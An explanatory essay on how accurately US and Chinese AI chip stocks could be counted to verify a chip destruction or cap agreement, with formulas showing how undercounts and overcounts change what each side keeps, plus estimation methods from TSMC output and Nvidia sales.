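# Counting AI Chips for a Destruction or Cap Agreement: How Accurate the Counts Are and Why Errors Matter

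## What the agreements would require and why a count is needed

Some researchers who think AI is developing too fast have proposed that rival states slow it down by limiting the hardware it runs on. In a destruction agreement, the United States and China would each destroy an agreed share of their AI chips. Under a chip cap, each could hold no more than an agreed number of chips, or an agreed amount of computing power. Under either agreement, the two governments would need to know how many chips each side has, including any it does not admit to. No government appears to have proposed such an agreement, and public estimates of chip numbers vary considerably.

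### AI chips and how to add them up

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. Most of that work is multiplications that do not depend on one another, so an AI chip can perform thousands of them at once. Companies train models on tens of thousands of these chips in data centres, then use the same kinds of chip to run the finished models for customers.

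Computing power, or "compute", limits AI development because a given training run takes a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic. A developer with half the chips needs about twice as long or has to train a smaller model. But better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, and Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that nobody understands well how training compute translates into performance. Destroying half the chips would therefore slow progress by an amount that is hard to predict. Chips interest treaty designers mainly because they are physical objects that can be traced and counted, and they come from a very concentrated supply chain. For these reasons, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse call compute the ingredient of AI most like uranium.

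Counting the objects is not quite the same as counting the computing power, because some chips are much faster than others. Analysts therefore often convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The research group Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. (For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic it uses their 16-bit performance.) On this measure Google's TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100s. A small mixed fleet then has two quite different totals:

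| Chip | Physical chips | H100e per chip | H100e in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 2,300 |
| Whole fleet | 2,000 | | 3,300 |

Suppose a treaty required the owner to destroy half of this fleet. If that means half of the physical chips, the owner can scrap all the H100s and keep 2,300 H100e, about 70% of the computing power. If it means half of the H100e, the owner must destroy 1,650 H100e, which means all the H100s and 283 of the TPUs. A sensible owner will scrap the slowest chips first, so a treaty that counts physical chips would remove a smaller share of the computing power than of the chips.

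H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed and ignore memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, even though its larger and faster memory lets it finish many tasks sooner. Negotiators would have to agree on a conversion table, and each side would want low ratings for its own chips.

The choice of unit also affects comparisons between countries. In December 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, rated the H200 about 30% more powerful than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, so a thousand 910Cs match roughly 770 H200s. It also cited public estimates that, adjusted for performance, American firms would make at least twenty times as many chips as Chinese firms in 2025 and at least fifty times as many in 2026. The gap in physical chips would be narrower.

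### The proposal to destroy a fraction of the chips

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, set out the destruction proposal in a post of a few sentences. He was answering a common complaint that the United States and China could never verify a deal to slow AI. He replied that at least one kind of deal is easy to enforce, in which each country destroys a fraction of its chips when AI reaches some level of capability. He thinks a well-executed comprehensive agreement would probably be better, since both countries could keep using their chips for safety research or ordinary business. But someone would then have to check that the chips were not also advancing AI capabilities, which he considers much harder than checking that a chip no longer works.

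The comparison with nuclear inspections supports Greenblatt's view that checking how chips are used is harder than checking that they have been destroyed. An inspector at an enrichment plant can measure how far the operator has enriched the uranium, and the level differs sharply between power-station fuel and bomb material. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse observe that computations leave no such physical trace, so an inspector who walks through a data centre cannot easily tell a permitted use from a forbidden one. They propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to monitor the chip's traffic and block computations that break the agreed rules. In June 2025 this processor was still a design. Others propose putting inspectors inside the AI companies, with access to the logs, code and staff, which they argue needs no new technology. If they are right, the gap between checking use and checking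 destruction is smaller than Greenblatt suggests. But these inspectors can only watch the data centres they know about, so checking use also requires a count of the chips.

Greenblatt refers readers to a related post, "Cull the GPUs", by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo has since put his name to a far more elaborate proposal, the group's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and also known as Plan A. It is a scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a forecast, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. According to a second-hand summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would control the supply of chips and keep them at work in audited data centres, with 98.5% of all chips tracked and only 1.5% untracked.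 Plan A would also depend on verification technology that, according to the same summary, takes one to two years to develop, whereas Greenblatt's deal could go ahead without it.

Under Greenblatt's proposal, the destruction would happen "at some level of AI capability", and so at some future date, when both stocks are larger than today and the two governments may be frightened and in a hurry. An estimate made now would be out of date by then, so the parties need a counting method they can update quickly.

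### How a cap differs from a cut

A destruction agreement removes a proportion of each country's compute, whereas a cap usually sets an absolute limit, so the two would affect the United States and China very differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay of November 2025, put American compute at about ten times China's. If the stocks are 100 and 10 units and each side destroys half, they end up with 50 and 5, and the American lead is still ten to one. An equal cap of 10 units would require the United States to give up 90% of its compute and China to give up none. Negotiators could set unequal caps to preserve the ratio, but they would need to count both stocks to know what it is.

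Destruction happens once, and new chips start to replace the old ones the next day unless the parties also restrict production. By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, American firms would refill their data centres far faster than Chinese firms would, so a cut with no limit on new chips would look unfavourable to China. A cap applies for as long as it is in force, but the parties must keep the count up to date by adding the chips that arrive and subtracting the ones that fail.

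An agreement to destroy half of each side's chips needs a baseline count, meaning an estimate of each side's stock on the day the agreement starts, because the amount to be destroyed depends on it. Governments could write a cap, such as "no more than a million H100e", without a count, but they would need one to tell whether anyone was complying.

Both deals also need a rule for deciding whose total each chip counts toward. Epoch AI counts a rented chip under the cloud company that owns it, not the AI developer that uses it, and its Chinese total excludes computing power that Chinese firms rent from clouds abroad. A treaty could reasonably adopt a different rule, which would change the baseline.

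### Three separate tasks

Verifying either deal means making a baseline count, confirming the destruction or the cap, and showing that nothing was left out. Greenblatt's argument that destruction is easy to check applies to the second of these.

Suppose a state agrees to destroy half its chips and submits a declaration stating that it has 1,000,000 and where they are. Inspectors visit the listed sites, match serial numbers against the list and watch 500,000 chips go through a shredder. They can be very confident that those chips were destroyed. Now suppose the state has another 100,000 chips in a building it did not mention. Every entry in the declaration is accurate and the inspectors have made no mistakes, but the cut misses those 100,000 chips because the declaration lacks completeness, meaning that it does not list every chip.

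Inspecting the declared sites, however carefully, will not reveal an undeclared one. Evidence that the list of sites is complete has to come from other sources, such as chipmakers' records of what they made and sold, satellite images, or electricity use. The same is true under a cap, because inspectors can count the chips at every declared site each month and still not know what the undeclared sites contain.

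An independent baseline count can help check whether a declaration is complete, provided the count is accurate enough. Suppose the other side's analysts had estimated the stock at 1,100,000 chips before they saw the declaration of one million. If their estimate is accurate to within 5%, the true figure is between 1,045,000 and 1,155,000, so the declared figure is too low and they have solid grounds for demanding an explanation. If it is accurate only to within 20%, the range is 880,000 to 1,320,000, which includes the declared figure, so the estimate would not reveal the 100,000 hidden chips.

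### Can agencies count to within 5%?

One commenter on Greenblatt's post observed that the scheme assumes both countries have a good sense of how many chips the other's developers control, which seemed "doable but not trivial" and worth working towards now. Another writer replied that intelligence agencies on either side could probably estimate the other's stock to within 5% easily, and that this would be enough for a minimal version of the deal. The writer reasoned that normal business records will exist because neither country is likely to start actively hiding chips until quite late. Governments could improve the estimate by proving to each other how many chips they have as part of the negotiation.

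The next reply called this plausible, even likely, but doubted that anyone could be confident of it. Public estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production by Bloomberg and the research firm SemiAnalysis differ by 50%, and the writer did not expect American or Chinese intelligence to do better than independent researchers within the next few years. Even good records might not settle the matter, because China and the United States could each rationally distrust production documents that the other's manufacturers had created and shared, especially under time pressure. The writer added that bigger cuts require more accurate counts. If a country is supposed to lose 90% of its chips and the count misses 5% of the total, the country keeps about 50% more chips than intended.

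The 50% gap is weaker evidence than it appears because it concerns one manufacturer's output in one year, while the 5% refers to a country's whole stock. If that year's output made up a fifth of the stock, a 50% error in it would shift the total by about 10%, which is twice the proposed tolerance but far from hopeless. Disagreements among outsiders also don't show how accurately an agency with access to private records could count chips. However, the optimistic comment gives no evidence of how accurately any agency counts chips today, and it doesn't specify whether the 5% refers to physical chips or to computing power.

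The objection about trust seems more serious. The optimist's case depends on records existing, and the companies that make, sell and install the chips very probably have them. But records held in California are useful to the Chinese government only if it believes them. The sceptic accepted that governments might make the true numbers clear if they wanted to, and concluded that independent researchers and intelligence agencies should both track the chip supply precisely.

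### What governments have agreed so far

As of 24 November 2026, the American and Chinese governments were discussing AI but, as far as their public statements show, not limits on the number of chips. At their September summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The quoted passages don't mention chips and are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

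The plans for the next round were similarly modest. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a 2 October commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) on the Chinese side's expectations, listed three likely topics: a common grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework with room for more countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

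Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both saw safeguards, "at least on a minimal basis", as a good thing, but that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent reported the most concrete result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The dialogue was due to resume on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a 21 November report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News).

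US export controls limit China's stock of chips but not the United States' own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department tightened the rules again three days before the summit, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Such controls give Chinese buyers a reason not to disclose what chips they have.

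Outside observers expect little more for now. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

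## How a counting error changes what is left

Suppose a state has 1,000,000 AI chips and agrees to destroy 90% of them, but the baseline count finds only 950,000. Inspectors watch the state destroy 90% of the counted chips, or 855,000. It still has the other 95,000 counted chips plus the 50,000 that the count missed, or 145,000 in all. A count that was 5% too low has left the state with 45% more chips than the 100,000 the agreement intended.

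### The leftover formula

The same steps work for any cut and any error. Let f be the cut, here the share of the counted stock that the state destroys, and let u be the uncounted share, meaning the share of the true stock that the count misses. If the true stock is 1, the count finds 1 − u and the state destroys f(1 − u). As a share of the true stock, this leaves

leftover = 1 − f(1 − u) = (1 − f) + fu

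The term 1 − f is what the parties intended to leave. The term fu is the excess, made up of chips that the state would have destroyed if the count had found them. Dividing the leftover by the intended leftover gives

leftover ÷ intended leftover = 1 + fu/(1 − f)

To get the excess as a share of the intended leftover, then, multiply the uncounted share by f/(1 − f). That factor is 1 for a 50% cut, 9 for a 90% cut and 99 for a 99% cut. If the count misses 5% of the stock, the results are:

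| Cut (f) | Intended leftover | Actual leftover | Excess over the intended leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 45% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% | 495% (nearly six times the intended leftover) |

The excess hardly grows between the last two rows, from 4.5% of the original stock to 4.95%. But the intended leftover falls from 10% to 1%, so the excess is far larger relative to it.

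How much this matters depends on why the parties want the cut. A government that just wants less computing power should still prefer the 99% cut, even with a bad count, because it leaves 5.95% of the stock instead of 14.5%. The excess can never be larger than u, however deep the cut. The error is more serious if the parties chose 99% because they thought nobody could train a dangerous model on 1% of the stock, and 6% turns out to be enough. If the count misses 5%, destroying every known chip will still leave 5% of the stock.

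The formula works in physical chips or in H100e, but u can be quite different in the two units. If a state has 950,000 counted H100s and 50,000 hidden chips that are each as fast as 2.3 H100s, like Google's TPUv7, it has hidden 5% of its chips but 10.8% of its computing power (115,000 of 1,065,000 H100e). After a 90% cut in its counted computing power, it would have almost twice the intended amount left. A state that wanted to cheat would presumably hide its best chips, so a count in physical chips would understate the share of computing power it had hidden.

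### Fixed allowances and caps

For a 90% cut with 5% of chips uncounted, the sceptical commenter on Greenblatt's post added the missing 5% to the intended 10% and got an excess of 50% rather than 45%. Both figures are correct, but they apply to different rules.

If the rule is "destroy 90% of the counted chips", hiding chips slightly reduces the number a state may openly keep. In the opening example, hiding 50,000 chips lowers the count, so the state may openly keep 95,000 chips instead of 100,000. If the rule is instead "keep no more than 100,000 chips", the state openly keeps the full 100,000 as well as the 50,000 hidden ones, which gives the commenter's total of 150,000.

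The second rule is a chip cap. When the cap equals the intended leftover, the formula becomes

leftover = (1 − f) + u

so every hidden chip adds one chip to the allowance. With 5% uncounted, the excess is 10% when the cap is half the original stock, 50% when it is a tenth and 500% when it is a hundredth. In each case that is five percentage points more than under the proportional rule. The difference is trivial for deep reductions but doubles the excess for a reduction of one half. The reward for hiding a chip doubles too. Under a 50% cut the owner could have kept half of its declared chips anyway, so hiding one gains it half a chip on average, whereas under a cap it gains a whole one.

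A state whose total is below the cap gains no extra chips by hiding some until later purchases bring its declared chips up to the cap. Since a cap stays in force for years, the parties also have to worry about new chips that never enter the count. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to verify AI agreements, point out that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. The baseline error would then not grow, and would gradually shrink as the hidden chips wore out. If 20,000 new chips a year escaped the monitors, a hidden stock of 50,000 would reach 150,000 after five years, ignoring failures.

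### How accurate the count has to be

Negotiators might prefer to start from the excess they can accept and work back to the accuracy they need. Call the acceptable excess d, as a share of the intended leftover. For a proportional cut, fu/(1 − f) must be no more than d, which means

u ≤ d(1 − f)/f

In the next table, d is 10%, so a state meant to keep 100,000 chips could end up with at most 110,000. The table also gives the permitted error in H100e for two example stocks.

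| Cut | Largest uncounted share | In a stock of 10 million H100e | In a stock of 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 111,000 | 11,100 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 10,100 | 1,010 |

Under a cap, the hidden chips must not exceed d times the cap, or 5%, 1% and 0.1% of the original stock for the same three reductions.

The last two columns give a rough idea of what the analysts would have to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. In a stock of 10 million H100e, one hidden site of 100,000 would use up nearly the whole margin for a 90% cut, and one of 10,000 would do the same for a 99% cut. In the smaller stock, a site of 10,000 would use up nearly the whole margin for a 90% cut and would be about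 ten times the margin for a 99% cut.

A 50% cut leaves far more room for counting errors. Koopmanschap and Barten use a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips and expect that researchers could trace all but roughly a million to an owner. The untraced chips are about 5% of the total, which is within the 10% limit for a 50% cut but well over the 1.1% limit for a 90% cut. This comparison is rough because many of the untraced chips may belong to small companies with nothing to hide, but if most of them were in one country, they could be much more than 5% of that country's stock. Plan A's target of leaving 1.5% of chips untracked is close to but still above the limit for a 90% cut, and about fifteen times the limit for a 99% cut.

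The 10% figure for d is arbitrary. Arms control offers a principle for choosing d, but not a specific number. Ford (2010), writing in *The New Atlantis*, describes the Nitze-Baker standard as the closest thing to an official American test of effective verification. Under the original version, associated with the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, the United States had to be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. James Baker, as Secretary of State, added that the United States should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

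For chips, the first part of the standard means asking what a state could do with the excess before its rival found out. An extra 5,000 H100e might be harmless if the permitted stock is five million, but decisive if the permitted stock is too small to train a frontier model. The acceptable excess may depend less on a percentage than on how much computing power a dangerous project needs, which better algorithms would reduce over time. Ford considers an outright ban the hardest kind of nuclear agreement to verify. In the formula, a ban means f = 1, so the permitted error is zero whatever the value of d.

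The permitted error is a limit on u, whereas a claim such as the forum's "within 5%" describes the accuracy of an independent estimate. A tolerance that seems to permit a 5% error can permit almost twice that when the estimate is low and the declaration is dishonest. Suppose the true stock is 1,000,000 chips and the rival's estimate is about 952,000, as low as a 5% margin allows. The rival would have no firm grounds to reject a declaration within 5% of its own estimate, which could be as low as 905,000. A state that knew this could declare 905,000 chips and hide 95,000. Then u would be 9.5%, and after a 90% cut the state would have 86% more chips than intended. The state would be taking a risk, because a declaration of 905,000 would look suspicious if the rival's estimate were actually 1,000,000.

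### Counting too many chips

Estimates can also be too high. An estimate based on sales includes chips that have since failed unless the analysts correctly allow for them, and a government may choose the top of the range to be safe.

Suppose a state has 1,000,000 chips, its rival estimates 1,050,000, and the agreement requires the state to destroy a fixed number equal to 90% of the estimate. It must destroy 945,000, which leaves it 55,000 instead of 100,000. If the estimate exceeds the true stock by a share o, the leftover is

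leftover = (1 − f) − fo

so an overcount costs the state exactly as much as an undercount of the same size would have gained it. For a 99% cut, the state would have to destroy 1,039,500 chips, which is more than it owns. Compliance becomes impossible whenever o is greater than (1 − f)/f, or about 11% for a 90% cut and 1% for a 99% cut.

An agreement to destroy a share of the chips that inspectors have seen would avoid this. The state would destroy 900,000 and keep 100,000, as intended. But its rival would still believe that another 50,000 chips were hidden somewhere. The state would have a hard time proving otherwise, because it can produce a chip to prove that it exists but has nothing comparable to show that a chip doesn't. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of verifying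 AI agreements. Even if the state let inspectors search one suspicious building after another, its rival could still think the chips were somewhere else.

Broken chips are an obvious source of such disputes. A draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), treats broken or retired chips as functional until someone has certified their destruction. This rule stops a state from declaring working chips broken and using them elsewhere, but an honest operator that discards failed chips without certification will appear to have more chips than it does. Chips scrapped before the agreement would presumably have no certificates, so the parties would need another way to agree on how many there were.

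Governments have found gaps of this kind in accounts of their own nuclear material. Acton (2009) compared how much material Britain and the United States should have had, according to calculations, with how much they measured:

| Material | Calculated (tonnes) | Measured (tonnes) | Measured minus calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| British plutonium | 3.22 | 3.51 | +0.29 |
| British highly enriched uranium | 21.64 | 21.86 | +0.22 |
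| American plutonium | 102.3 | 99.5 | −2.8 |
| American highly enriched uranium | 623.5 | 620.3 | −3.2 |

Britain had about 9% more plutonium than calculated, while the United States had nearly 3% less. A hostile inspector with only the American calculation and the measurement might have concluded that the United States was hiding 2.8 tonnes. Acton concludes that even honest accounting leaves an uncertainty of at least a few per cent of production.

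Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium, some of which ends up in waste or decays. A chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number and does not turn into something else. The nuclear figures probably overstate the error that careful owners would make in counting chips they still have, but they may be a better guide for chips the owners no longer have because of resale, failure or scrapping. An unexplained gap of 2% or 3% in the records for this second group would not by itself be good evidence of cheating, though for a 90% cut it would exceed the 1.1% limit.

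### When one side has ten times as many chips

A 5% error also means something different to each side when their stocks are unequal. With the earlier illustrative stocks of 100 and 10 units, it is 5 units for the larger side and half a unit for the smaller. Those stocks match the tenfold American lead estimated by Astral Codex Ten. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, put the lead at about fivefold in 2025.

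Suppose the larger side has 100 units of chips and the smaller side has 10. If the larger side hides 5% of its chips, the 5 hidden units equal half the smaller side's stock. The smaller side would have to hide half its chips to conceal as many. If the larger side's lead were fivefold instead of tenfold, the same 5 units would equal a quarter of the smaller side's stock.

The next table shows the larger side's lead after each cut, assuming that at most one side hides anything.

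| Cut | Both honest | Larger side hides 5% | Smaller side hides 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 to 5 (10 times) | 52.5 to 5 (10.5 times) | 50 to 5.25 (9.5 times) |
| 90% | 10 to 1 (10 times) | 14.5 to 1 (14.5 times) | 10 to 1.45 (6.9 times) |
| 99% | 1 to 0.1 (10 times) | 5.95 to 0.1 (59.5 times) | 1 to 0.595 (1.7 times) |

Cheating on this scale barely changes the balance after a 50% cut, but after a 90% cut the larger side's excess of 4.5 units is more than four times everything the smaller side has left. The smaller side would have good reason to refuse the deeper cut unless it could count the larger side's stock with an error far below 5%.

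If the larger side starts with 100 units of chips and the smaller side with 10, the larger side is at less risk from a 90% cut than from a 99% cut. After a 90% cut, the smaller side could match it only by having hidden its entire stock. After a 99% cut, a smaller side that had hidden just 1 unit would have 1.09 units, while an honest larger side would have 1. Hiding chips equal to 1% of the larger side's original stock would erase its tenfold lead.

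If both sides hide 5%, they are left with 14.5 and 1.45 after a 90% cut. Both keep more than they should, but the lead is still tenfold because equal percentage errors preserve the ratio. Governments that care mainly about relative strength could accept a poor count if they believed it was equally poor on both sides, but that would be hard to establish. The same percentage error is also a larger number of chips in a larger stock. To know the other's stock to within half a unit, the larger side needs an estimate accurate to 5%, while the smaller side needs one accurate to 0.5%.

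### Random and systematic errors

Suppose 100 data centres each have 10,000 chips, and analysts estimate the number at each one. A typical estimate is off by 1,000 chips, or 10%, with some too high and others too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel when the estimates are added. The typical error in the total grows with the square root of the number of data centres, so it is 10 times 1,000, or 10,000 chips, which is only 1% of the million chips in the whole stock.

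If every estimate is 10% too low for the same reason, the errors don't cancel and the total is 100,000 too low. A bad assumption about how many chips fit into a given building or run on a given power supply could cause this. Surveying more data centres would reduce the random error but not the systematic one. A range calculated from the scatter between estimates can therefore be narrow and still exclude the true figure.

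Public data on chips have systematic gaps. Epoch AI estimated that its dataset of GPU clusters covered 10–20% of such clusters by computing power as of early 2025. Coverage was 43% for Meta, 10% for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and about 2% for Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Scaling up all three by assuming 15% coverage would give an estimate nearly three times the true number for Meta, two-thirds of it for AWS, and less than a seventh of it for the Chinese-market chips. These errors might balance in the world total, but a treaty needs a figure for each country.

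Smuggling also tends to push a given country's count in one direction. A count of China's legal imports and domestic production would miss every smuggled chip. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is that these chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. If exporters' records still list them under the countries that first received them, the estimates for those countries will be too high. National totals could therefore be badly wrong even if the world total is correct.

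Even an accurate count becomes too low if the stock is growing. If the stock doubles every year, a count that was perfect a month ago now misses 5.6% of it, and one from three months ago misses 16%. A baseline that was accurate when analysts finished it could be well outside the limit for a 90% cut by the time negotiators signed the agreement. Freezing deliveries during the talks or keeping a reliable record of each new shipment would avoid this problem.

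Correcting a count can also turn random errors into a systematic one. An owner has good reason to complain if analysts credit one of its data centres with too many chips, and can let them in to check, but it has no reason to report an undercount. Suppose the owner of the 100 data centres gets all the high estimates corrected and says nothing about the low ones. If the errors follow a bell curve, the remaining errors are all undercounts and average about 400 chips per data centre across all 100. The typical error in the total was 1% before the corrections, but the count is now about 4% too low, and a 90% cut based on it would leave the owner with 36% more chips than intended.

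## Estimating the world stock from factory output and sales

Analysts usually estimate the world's stock of AI chips first, then split it among countries and owners. A few companies make nearly all the chips, and some publish enough about their business for outsiders to work out roughly how many they sell. Analysts can either start from factory output or divide the chipmakers' revenue by the price of a chip.

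### From wafer to server

An AI chip begins on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Each wafer holds dozens of copies of the same circuit, and each copy becomes a separate die. Defects ruin some dies, and the fraction that pass testing is called the yield. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components data puts the yield at 50–85% for advanced processes. Larger dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect.

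A working die then needs very fast memory beside it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips. TSMC joins the die and the memory in a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that CoWoS places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. If this step fails, both the die and its memory are wasted. Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro and others then build the finished chips into servers.

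| Stage | Main companies | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC | Quarterly revenue for each process |
| Packaging | TSMC | Analysts' estimates of monthly capacity |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Some revenue figures and estimated market shares |
| Finished chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, Huawei | Revenue for some makers, occasional unit figures |
| Servers | Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro and others | Reported prices |

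Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the finished chip goes on sale, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. An inspector at TSMC could therefore see chips in production two months or more before they appeared in sales figures.

### Counting from factory output

The production method follows the same steps:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

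TSMC does not publish the number of wafers, so even this method starts with revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from wafers made on its 3 nm process. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 per wafer, which gives 400,000 wafers. Its price range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives 364,000 to 471,000. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000, which is close to Epoch AI's central figure.

The harder problem is that most of these wafers become processors for phones and computers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025. An error of one percentage point in that share would change the estimated number of AI chips by about a tenth. Packaging and memory are much better guides, because the same four companies accounted for about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity and 90% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM)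 market by value.

Suppose a designer orders 10,000 logic wafers with 60 dies each, 12,000 packaging wafers with room for 30 chips each, and 36 million gigabytes of HBM. Each chip needs one die and 80 gigabytes of HBM, the same amount as an H100.

| Input | Calculation | Chips it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 10,000 × 60 × 70% yield | 420,000 |
| Packaging | 12,000 × 30 | 360,000 |
| Memory | 36,000,000 ÷ 80 | 450,000 |

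Packaging limits production to 360,000 chips, and if 3% of packages fail, the designer ends up with 349,200. An analyst who looked only at the logic wafers would have estimated 407,400, which is 17% too high. Knowing the packaging limit also makes the die yield less important. If the die yield could be anything from 50% to 85%, there would be enough dies for between 300,000 and 510,000 chips before packaging losses, but the packaging limit rules out anything above 360,000.

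The limiting stage changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that the four companies used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025. By the last quarter of 2025, they used only 84% of CoWoS capacity but 97% of the HBM.

When the dies are the limit, errors in the inputs multiply. Suppose an analyst's typical errors are 10% for the number of wafers, 5% for dies per wafer, 20% for die yield and 3% for packaging yield. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the result is the square root of the sum of their squares:

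√(10² + 5² + 20² + 3²) ≈ 23%

Almost all of this error comes from the yield. Learning the exact number of wafers would reduce the error only to about 21%, so an agreement that gave inspectors access to TSMC's wafer records but not its yields would barely improve the estimate. If all four inputs were too high at once, the estimate would be 43% too high.

Epoch AI uses factory output to check its estimates of chip sales, not to make a separate count. Its components model starts from those sales estimates, calculates how much packaging and memory the chips needed, and compares the result with the available supply. If the chips needed more packaging than TSMC could provide, the sales estimate or the assumptions about each chip would have to be wrong.

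The ceiling also limits how many chips could be missing from the sales figures. If the unexplained 13% of CoWoS capacity in 2025 all went into similar chips, the four companies' total would be about 15% higher. Some of that capacity was probably used for other designers' chips and some may have gone unused, so the real gap should be smaller. But even a tenth of that 15% would exceed the 1.1% limit for a 90% cut.

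A large unexplained remainder can also reflect real purchases by other buyers. In the last quarter of 2024, the four companies accounted for only 64% of the HBM that Epoch AI thinks the industry sold, which left about $2.65 billion unexplained. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling HBM at the time, before American export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped them about seven million stacks in December alone, which Epoch AI values at $1.3–1.7 billion.

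### Counting from sales

The sales method uses a company's revenue from AI chips, each model's share of that revenue and each model's average price, so it doesn't require yield estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data gives enough detail to repeat the calculation for Nvidia's financial year from February 2024 to January 2025, when its "compute" revenue was $102.3 billion.

About 13% of that came from the H20, a much slower chip Nvidia designed for China under the export rules. Another $11 billion came from Blackwell, the generation that followed the H100 and H200. The table assigns the rest to the H100 and H200 and uses the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges.

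| Model | Revenue | Average price | Physical chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $78.0 billion | $28,200 | 2.77 million |
| H20 | $13.3 billion | $12,200 | 1.09 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $37,000 | 0.30 million |
| Total | $102.3 billion | | 4.16 million |

Epoch AI's full model gives about 2.67 million H100s and H200s and 0.96 million H20s for calendar year 2024. The simple version gives slightly higher figures, partly because it treats all of Nvidia's compute revenue as chip sales, although some of that revenue comes from software, cloud services and server parts.

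Price is one obvious source of error. Epoch AI puts the 2024 price of an H100 or H200 at $25,000 to $32,000, and going from the low end to the high end cuts the estimated number of these chips from 3.12 million to 2.44 million. The split of revenue between models is a less obvious source. If $5 billion of the revenue assigned to the H100 and H200 really came from the H20, the correct count would have 177,000 fewer H100s and H200s and 410,000 more H20s. The original estimate would then be too low by 233,000 physical chips but too high by about 116,000 H100e of computing power, because an H20 has only about 0.15 times the computing power of an H100.

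Nvidia has given outsiders an unusually good way to check these figures. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped four million H100s and H200s and three million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The errors nearly cancel in the total chip count, which is only 2% too low, but they cancel less in computing power. If a Blackwell chip is worth 2.5 H100s, the model's estimate of total computing power is about 7% too low.

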